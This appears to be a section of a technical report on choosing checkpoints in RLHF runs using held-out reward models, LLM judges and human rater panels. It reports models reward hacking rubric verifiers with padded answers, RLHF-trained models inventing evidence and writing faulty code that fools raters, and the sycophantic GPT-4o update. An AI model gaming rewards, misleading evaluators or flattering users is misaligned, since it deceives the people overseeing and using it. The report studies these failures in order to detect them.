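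Selection regret alone would give the wrong answer here, because it compares a checkpoint only with others from the same run, and giving up data for the held-out model lowers the whole quality curve. The fair measure is the gold quality of the checkpoint each arrangement selects. In the example with eight checkpoints, keeping the last one gives a quality of 1.35. Suppose that halving the data lowers the peak by 3%, from 1.78 to 1.73, and that the held-out model picks a checkpoint with a regret of 0.08. The resulting quality is 1.65, a large improvement over 1.35. Using all the data for both models, with different seeds, would do better still if the regret stayed below 0.13. The main question the experiment could settle is whether the regret would stay that low, which matters a great deal for a team with only a few thousand comparisons.

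The simulation would probably make held-out reward models look better than they would with real preference data. All its label errors are random, and a second sample of data can reveal random errors. Human raters also make consistent errors, which both the training and held-out reward models would learn. If a split did badly even in the simulation, there would be little reason to trust it with real data.

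## Scoring checkpoints with a stronger language model as judge

An LLM judge from another developer can catch mistakes that a held-out reward model would share with the training reward, because the judge was trained on different data. The team also doesn't need to train the judge. It writes a prompt, sends the judge the checkpoints' answers and counts the verdicts.

The main weakness of this method is that its results depend on the prompt. The experiments below show that the same judges can rank a trained checkpoint above the untrained model under one prompt and below it under another.

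### Formats for the verdict

A judge can compare each checkpoint's answer with a fixed baseline model's, which gives every checkpoint a win rate against the same opponent. It can also compare two checkpoints' answers directly, or grade one answer at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt such as "lists at least three symptoms". With a rubric, the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

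Comparing eight checkpoints with a fixed baseline takes eight sets of comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. The baseline shouldn't be much worse than the checkpoints, so a checkpoint from the middle of the run is a better choice than the starting policy. In the example with eight checkpoints, checkpoints 4 and 8 would win 86% and 79% of comparisons against the starting policy, and 52% and 42% against checkpoint 3. The larger gap against checkpoint 3 separates them more clearly, even though win rates near 50% are noisier.

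In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sent the judge all of a prompt's rubric criteria in one call and asked for an explanation and a true-or-false verdict on each. They told the judge to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part. Grading each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so a single call is probably good enough.

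The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, among twelve biases of LLM judges. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of prompts, and otherwise prefers checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 8 in 61% of cases. If checkpoint 8 always comes first, checkpoint 4 wins only 49% of the time and the team picks the wrong checkpoint. With both orders, checkpoint 4 wins 59% of the time. A pair whose winner changes with the order counts as a tie.

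The prompt and the judge's version have to stay the same for all checkpoints. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an update that made the judge harsher halfway through a run would look like a decline in the checkpoints' quality. It's safest to request a dated version, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for one of their benchmarks, and to score every checkpoint again if anything changes.

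The judge should also come from a different model family than the training scorer, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. If the scorer is a learned reward model, the judge should not share a family with the reward model's base model or with any model that labelled its preference data. For example, if GPT-4 supplied the labels, another GPT model isn't an independent judge.

### Agreement on single answers and on whole models

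Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, gave GPT-5.2 the answers from 39,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons that hadn't ended in a tie, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Its choice matched the human vote in 68.34% of them. The comparisons covered 70 models, most of which are now old.

This figure is modest, but individual votes are noisy. In the simulated data that Aouad and colleagues used, even a perfect judge would have matched only 66.4% of the labels. People also disagree with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the majority vote of three crowdworkers on each pair of answers. Another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time, and a pool of LLM judges 65% of the time.

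A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank checkpoints correctly. Let w be the share of comparisons in which people prefer checkpoint A to checkpoint B, and let a be the judge's agreement rate. If the judge is equally likely to disagree whichever answer people preferred, its own win rate for A is

w·a + (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5).

With a = 0.68, a human win rate of 60% becomes about 54%. The team needs more prompts to detect this smaller gap, but the better checkpoint still comes out ahead for any a above 0.5.

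If the disagreements all favour one side, a judge with the same agreement rate can pick the wrong checkpoint. Suppose people prefer A in only 40% of comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them in 32% of all comparisons, each time choosing A because its answer is longer. The judge still agrees with people 68% of the time, but it gives A a win rate of 72% and so picks the worse checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning, from judgment biases, which are systematic responses to something irrelevant, such as length. Agreement on single comparisons reflects both, so agreement on the ranking of whole models is the better guide for choosing a checkpoint, as with the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested.

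Xu and Sun's results for GPT-4-1106-Preview show how far the two measures can diverge. People preferred the model's answer in 76.0% of 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with them 72.05% of the time, less than the 76% it would have reached by always picking GPT-4-1106-Preview, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.18 with the human votes. Yet these figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave the model a win rate of about 81%, five points above the human figure. That error doesn't matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it could reverse the order of two neighbouring checkpoints.

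### AlpacaFarm and the first uses of GPT-4 as the gold measure

*AlpacaFarm* is a simulator for RLHF research that replaces human annotators with LLM judges. Its best-known result is a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the ranking of eleven systems in simulation and their ranking with human feedback. The correlation was 0.94 among the methods that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves.

Dubois and colleagues used the same thirteen simulated annotators, built from different OpenAI models and prompts, to label the preference pairs that trained the reward models and to evaluate the trained policies. They flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. For evaluation, the annotators compared the policies with an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, on 805 instructions, with no labels flipped. This evaluation could expose overoptimization caused by noisy labels, but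 not mistakes the annotators shared.

The correlation is also weaker evidence about choosing between checkpoints than it seems. For the methods that learn from preferences, Dubois and colleagues compared a policy trained on simulated preferences and judged by LLMs with a different policy trained on human preferences and judged by people. Six systems were the same in both rankings, but most were far enough apart to be easy to rank. When people judged them against Davinci003, their win rates ran from 6.5% for LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning to 69.8% for GPT-4. The two closest had learned from example answers without any preferences. People gave the one trained on 10,000 examples a higher win rate than the one trained on 52,000 (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated annotators put them in the opposite order (36.7% against 39.2%). With standard errors of about 1.7 points, this reversal could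 be chance, but checkpoints from the same run often differ by as little.

The gains from training were harder to reproduce with human judges. In simulation, PPO raised the policy's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, against 44% for the model it started from. A team relying on the simulated annotators would have kept a checkpoint that people liked no better than the starting policy.

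When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, the win rate never showed the decline with more optimization that it showed with human preferences, so there was no warning sign of overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's labels varying far less than people's. Training the reward model on GPT-4's preferences probably also kept its scores close to GPT-4's evaluation.

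In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the gold measure for direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. These methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, so there is no separate reward model score to compare with the gold one. The researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to a human-written one.

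The win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. The formula of Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, fitted it with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Policies with a loose KL limit did best after training on only 25% of the data. Training loss and accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so the training statistics would not have located this peak.

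### Three frontier judges and a weak training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI provide the most detailed record so far of a judge's scores over a training run. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. An LLM judge, which they call the verifier, graded each answer against the question's rubric, and its score was the training reward. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

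Every 25 iterations, the policy answered the same 300 test questions per subject. A panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics and grading prompt as the verifier, so any difference between the panel's scores and the verifier's comes from the grader.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verifiers with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 questions per subject. They also compared all the graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The last column gives the macro-F1 against the experts, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing the criteria the experts passed and the criteria they failed.

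| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel | Credited wrongly | Rejected wrongly | Macro-F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 80.1 |

The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts, clearly better than the weak verifier and about as good as the strong one. So when the panel disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B, there's little human evidence that the panel is right.

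To track reward hacking during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Under the weak verifier, this rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate under the weak verifier also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The true rate of wrong credits is probably higher, because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member dissents. The rate could rise without an increase in the number of wrong credits, because once a policy has learned the criteria it can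 meet, fewer new credits are valid and the wrong ones make up a larger share.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of cases the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to the criterion. Asking the judge to quote the passage that satisfies each part of a criterion might prevent some of these errors.

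Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to a fixed sample of 1,000 conversations. The table gives the results for the run with the weak verifier.

| Training step | Panel score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 |
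| 150 | 0.358 | 0.275 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 |

The verifier's own score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint in every run. Choosing step 450 on that basis would lose 0.015 on HealthBench, about a fifth of the gain since the start of training. (The paper's stated figure is a quarter, but its table of scores works out to a fifth.) Choosing step 250, where the panel's score peaked, would lose 0.002. The panel scored step 350 equally well, but choosing that later checkpoint would lose 0.008.

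Under the strong verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450, so choosing the last checkpoint would have lowered it by only 0.003. Every checkpoint in that run from step 200 onwards also beat the best checkpoint from the weak verifier's run. If a team can afford a better training judge, that may help more than careful selection afterwards. But there was only one run per setting, so the exact positions of the peaks could partly be luck.

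### A falling gold score and a rising training score

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar protocol with two judges. Qwen3-8B was trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions from other benchmarks. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the science questions came from ResearchQA.

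In the medical run, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score kept climbing to 72%. By step 600 the gap was 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge cannot explain this, because it would only shift the curve. The argument also holds for a judge that makes mistakes at a fixed rate. Let Q be the true share of criteria that the answers meet. If the judge wrongly credits a share f of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share n of the met ones, its score is

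Q(1 − n) + (1 − Q)f = f + (1 − n − f)Q.

If f and n are the same for every checkpoint and add up to less than 1, the score increases with Q, so both peak at the same checkpoint.

They acknowledge that the argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the policy changes. Suppose Q stayed at 31% throughout the medical run, but the gold judge became harsher as the answers grew more formulaic, and the share of met criteria it wrongly rejected rose by ten percentage points. Its score would fall by three points, which is about the drop observed. To explain the drop in the science run, that share would have to rise by about 32 percentage points, which is much less plausible.

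Yang and colleagues also found that, late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit. Checking for these problems doesn't require trusting the gold judge.

Rubric Dropout removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping about half the criteria raised the gold score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. A team that chose the peak checkpoint without dropout would therefore do better than one that used dropout and kept a late checkpoint. The peak scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of about 30 evaluations on the same questions.

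This study and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues are not fully independent, because both come from Scale AI, use rubrics from the same collection and have GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. They support the claim that a stronger judge can detect overoptimization against GPT-4o-mini's rubric scores, but they don't test whether it can detect overoptimization against a reward model trained on human preferences.

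### The same judges with and without the rubric

In both studies, the stronger judges graded against rubrics, so their scores showed only whether the answers met the listed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether meeting those criteria made the answers better. They had the panel compare the final checkpoint of the medical run with the strong verifier to the base model, the policy before training, on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they did not.

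Without the rubric, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers meet more criteria but also contain more false claims.

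The results on HealthBench fit this explanation. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to penalizing errors and unwanted content, and the disagreement was smaller. On prompts where neither verdict was a tie, the judges preferred the trained checkpoint 68% of the time with the HealthBench rubrics and the base model 57% of the time without them. These are correlations, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested whether changing the rubrics would remove the effect.

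The judges without the rubric, though, were told to score conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors lower than a short accurate one. The last instruction favours the base model's shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the two models' answers, so it isn't known which verdict patients or doctors would agree with. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers.

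### Prompting a judge to choose a checkpoint

A judge that holds the training rubric can detect a training judge that credits criteria the answers don't meet. It can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. A team that trains with rubrics should therefore score its checkpoints with two prompts, one with the rubric and one without, and keep the two curves separate. When the training reward is still rising, the curves can be read as follows:

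| Judge with the rubric | Judge without the rubric | Likely explanation | Checkpoint to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The policy is improving | A late one |
| Falling | Falling | The training judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet | The one where the two curves peak |
| Rising | Falling | The rubric rewards answers that aren't better overall | An early one, after people have compared it with a late one |

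The same reasoning applies when the training reward is a reward model. If that model favours long, detailed answers, a prompt asking the judge for the most thorough answer will repeat the mistake. The prompt should describe what users need from the answer and ask for an overall choice. It should also name faults that the training reward probably misses, such as false statements, padding and irrelevant material. The team should weight each fault according to what it wants from the model, because telling the judge to penalise length can distort its choices as badly as a preference for longer answers.

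The team should settle the prompt before seeing any verdicts on the checkpoints, so that it can't keep rewording the prompt until its favourite wins. As with a held-out reward model, it can test the wording on human-judged pairs of answers, one from an early checkpoint and one from a late one. It can also run two or three reasonable versions of the prompt. If the winners under each version are neighbouring checkpoints, the choice between them matters little. If an early checkpoint wins under one version and the last wins under another, the judge's verdicts aren't enough to choose between them, and people need to compare the two.

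## Comparing checkpoints with a small panel of human raters

RLHF is meant to satisfy people's judgments, so when a held-out reward model and an LLM judge disagree about two checkpoints, the obvious next step is to ask people. Human comparisons are slow, so teams usually save them for a few checkpoints that faster scorers have already picked out, as Meta did with the major versions of Llama 2.

Panel members may overrate the same answers as the reward model, because the model was trained on ratings from people much like them.

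### Choosing the raters

A team can recruit crowdworkers, people who know the subject, or its own staff. Crowdworkers are the easiest to hire and probably the closest to ordinary users. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote to the model, guessing that people who held more interesting conversations would also be better judges. They mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

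Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their raters much more closely. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. To avoid repeating this, the OpenAI team gave new labelers paid practice on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On one set of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chat answers are harder to compare than short summaries, so training can't explain all of the difference between 63% and 77%.

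Training raters closely makes sense when the team has a specific standard that it wants the model to meet. If the team wants to find out which checkpoint users will like, too much training is counterproductive because the raters learn to reproduce the researchers' taste.

Domain experts are necessary where an outsider can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, as in medicine. Staff are most useful for writing the instructions and checking a sample of the verdicts. They may recognize a checkpoint's habits or want a particular one to win, and judging by the 73% figure, they seem no more consistent than trained labelers. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, though, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion is a good way to settle what the instructions should say about a difficult case, but raters who have discussed a pair no longer vote on it independently.

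### Running blind comparisons

As with the other scorers, the checkpoints should all answer the same new prompts, and the team shouldn't reuse those prompts to report the chosen model's final quality. Stiennon and colleagues set aside 1,913 Reddit posts for choosing among models during development and excluded them from their published evaluations. The checkpoints should run with the sampling settings and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that users will get.

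Raters then see two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which. The software should randomize the left-right order and mix several pairs of checkpoints in each batch. Response time can also reveal which model wrote an answer. When Bai and colleagues compared a model that used best-of-n sampling, which took longer, with an ordinary one, they showed neither answer until both were complete.

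The instructions need to specify how raters should choose when one answer is better in one way and worse in another. This happens often with late checkpoints, whose answers may be more complete but less accurate. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers a list of qualities in rough order of importance, from whether a summary captured the essence of the post to whether it matched the post's style. They also had labelers write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss.

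**Ties.** Stiennon and colleagues' labelers marked their preference on a nine-point confidence scale, while Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure. Discarding ties can change the order of the checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A wins 30 comparisons against a baseline, loses 20 and ties 50, while checkpoint B wins 48, loses 36 and ties 16. Without the ties, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 57%. If each tie counts as half a win, A's is 55% and B's is 56%. Counting ties as half a win is better for choosing a checkpoint, because a tie is evidence that users won't notice much difference.

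When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 81% if the labelers had made their errors independently, so they share some of their disagreements with the researchers. Some disagreement may also come from the researchers' own inconsistency, which extra labelers can't remove. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A team choosing a checkpoint should probably do the same for most prompts, since it needs an accurate average more than a reliable verdict on any single pair.

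**Checks on the raters.** Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, so they could compare labelers with one another. Most batches also included summaries from the starting model and summaries written by people. This let the team check whether the labelers' standards drifted, and their preference between the two sources stayed about constant over time.

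Bai and colleagues saw signs that such drift may occur. They found smaller gaps between their early models' scores than in a previous study by the same group. A change in how the models sampled their answers may be one reason, but they suggest another may be that workers had got used to better models. A team should therefore collect all the comparisons for one decision in the same period, and not combine this month's verdicts on checkpoint 8 with last month's on checkpoint 4.

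When raters' preferences are surprising, someone should read the answers before overruling them. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written highlights that usually serve as the reference summary. The researchers inspected 20 cases in which the preference was strong and concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. In 13 of the cases, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article.

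### Single answers and live conversations

Showing raters two finished answers to a fixed prompt is the simpler design. Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so a difference in win rates can't come from one checkpoint getting easier prompts.

Bai and colleagues ran live conversations instead. A worker writes a message, two models each respond, and the worker chooses one response. The conversation continues from that response, and each choice counts as a win for the model that wrote it. This setup is closer to real use and can expose faults that appear only after several turns, such as contradicting an earlier answer.

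Comparing checkpoints in live conversations also makes the results harder to interpret. A conversation typically contained about four choices, all made by the same person on the same topic, so they provide less information than four separate comparisons. Each model also has to continue a conversation that the other partly wrote. If checkpoint 8 opens with a long, overconfident answer and the worker picks it, checkpoint 4 has to continue from there. A small panel is therefore better off using fixed prompts for most comparisons, plus a few dozen live conversations to look for problems that single answers can't reveal.

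### From wins to Elo scores

With only two checkpoints, the win rate is all a team needs. With three or more, it can combine the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If checkpoints A and B have scores E(A) and E(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B))/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit, and one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. A lead of 35 points corresponds to a win rate of 55%, a lead of 70 points to 60%, and a lead of 147 points to 70%. In the example with eight checkpoints, checkpoint 4 is about 75 points ahead of checkpoint 8 and about 17 points ahead of checkpoint 3.

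To fit the scores, Bai and colleagues use the number of times each model won. For models with N(A) and N(B) wins against each other, the log-likelihood of the result is

−N(A)·log(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) − N(B)·log(1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))),

where r = E/174. Adding this up over all pairs and finding the scores that make the total largest gives the Elo scores. The team can set one checkpoint's score to zero.

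For example, suppose raters compare each pair of three checkpoints 100 times. Checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 6 by 52 to 48 and checkpoint 8 by 61 to 39, and checkpoint 6 beats checkpoint 8 by 54 to 46. The fit puts checkpoint 4 about 26 points above checkpoint 6 and 65 above checkpoint 8. The direct comparison between checkpoints 4 and 8 alone would give a lead of 78 points, but the fit also uses their results against checkpoint 6, which together give a lead of only 42.

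The fit assumes that preferences lie on a single scale, which may be wrong. As Bai and colleagues point out, if A is 2 units of reward ahead of B and B is 2 ahead of C, people may not prefer A to C as often as a lead of 4 would imply. For the last two candidates, the direct comparison is more trustworthy than the fitted scores.

### People judging overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran the earliest published test that used human labelers to measure overoptimization of this kind of reward model. They used PPO to train a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens, all against the same 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They varied only the strength of the penalty on KL distance from the starting model, so some policies stayed close to it and others moved far away. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

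These policies were trained separately rather than saved as checkpoints from one run. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, so the results probably apply to checkpoints too.

Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, so the reward model's scores can be converted into a predicted win rate against those summaries. Light optimization improved the policies, according to the labelers. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policies' summaries less often than predicted, and eventually policies with higher predicted win rates did worse. In that range, choosing a checkpoint by reward would be worse than choosing at random.

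Samples from a policy 250 nats from its starting point show how bad the summaries became. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Others follow almost the same template, whether the post is about gymnastics, a roommate or a job search. The summaries still convey the gist of the post, which may be why the reward model scored them highly. Even a small panel would need only a few comparisons to reject this policy.

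The policies that Stiennon and colleagues kept were much closer to the start, at 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Choosing between checkpoints in that region is harder, and the experiment offers less guidance there. The team doesn't state how many comparisons the curve is based on, so readers can't work out how precisely the labelers located the peak.

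Labelers also agree less as policies improve. Two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time in the training data, but 60.4% of the time (with a standard error of about 6 points) when both summaries came from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. The 66.9% agreement between labelers that Stiennon and colleagues quote is for news summaries, a different task. Agreement should be higher when the summaries come from different checkpoints, because two summaries from the same policy are bound to be close in quality. Still, a panel comparing neighbouring checkpoints late in a run will get noisier verdicts than one comparing the start with the end.

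### Crowdworkers and the reward model on the same run

Bai and colleagues applied the human test to snapshots from a single kind of training run. They call it a rigorous way to check whether a reward model still matches people's preferences, but they used the split-half experiment described earlier because human comparisons were slow and expensive.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final models in live conversations, and fitted Elo scores to the choices. They also predicted the Elo scores from the reward model. The snapshots improved according to the crowdworkers, but the reward model greatly overestimated the improvement.

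To find out why, they computed the Elo curve in four ways. Each row of the table differs from the one above it in a single respect.

| Measurement | Text being judged | Judge | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Responses to held-out prompts | Reward model | Average reward |
| Average reward on crowdworker data | The crowdworkers' conversations | Reward model | Average reward |
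| Reward model's choices | The crowdworkers' conversations | Reward model | Elo from the response it scores higher in each pair |
| Crowdworker preferences | The crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers | Elo from the response they chose |

Moving from held-out prompts to real conversations accounted for a large share of the gap. With a held-out prompt, the policy writes one response at the end of a conversation that other models produced. In the live test, the two snapshots wrote the model's side of the conversation and the worker replied to it. Switching from average reward to the reward model's choices made little difference, so the gap didn't come from rewards that ranked responses correctly but had the wrong scale. Any remaining difference between the last two rows comes from the reward model and people disagreeing about the same pairs of responses.

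Much of what looked like the policy exploiting the reward model was therefore a mismatch between the test prompts and real use. A team whose held-out scorer and human panel disagree should first check whether they judged the same answers. If they didn't, the team can run the scorer on the panel's answers, which takes very little compute. Bai and colleagues were diagnosing the reward model, though, and don't report which checkpoint they would have chosen under each measurement, so the overestimate may not have affected the choice.

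Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers were also weak judges of accuracy. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken links, which Bai and colleagues note are among the easiest false claims to check.

### Training that makes raters worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests.

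They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward after seeing that people checking programs wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each.

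The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. For each task, raters judged the answers that the model gave to 250 sampled questions before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice.

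RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved of the models' answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
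|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance. They were confident in many of their mistakes, so giving more weight to confident raters wouldn't have helped much. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write faulty programs that passed every test the raters tried.

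To see how this would affect a choice between checkpoints, suppose that half of the early checkpoint's answers are correct, and that raters accept 80% of correct answers from either checkpoint and accept wrong answers at the rates in the first row. They would approve of 63% of the early checkpoint's answers, and of 70% of the late checkpoint's answers even if all of those were wrong. The panel would therefore choose the late checkpoint however much accuracy it had lost.

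The study may overstate the problem for a well-run panel. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people over ten minutes to read, so raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The correct answers themselves came from people without a time limit. The programming reward imitated the raters' own weak testing, so the reward and the raters were almost certain to share some blind spot. The raters also judged one answer at a time, whereas raters who see two contradictory answers know that at least one is wrong.

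The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by over 23 points even when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which had no special connection to the task. Ordinary preference data was enough to teach the model to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

The best protection against raters accepting wrong answers is to include questions with known answers among the panel's prompts. These questions measure each checkpoint's accuracy directly and show how often raters accept its wrong answers. If raters accept a much larger share of a late checkpoint's wrong answers than of an early one's, the panel's preference for the late checkpoint is suspect. Raters should also have enough time to check the answers and any documents or tools they need to do so.

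### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a release decision that went wrong for lack of the right evaluation is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began returning to the previous version the next day.

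OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets, and the A/B test both generally looked good before the release. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage with those for the old version. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy.

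OpenAI also ran "vibe checks", in which internal experts spent time talking to the model. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, though people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

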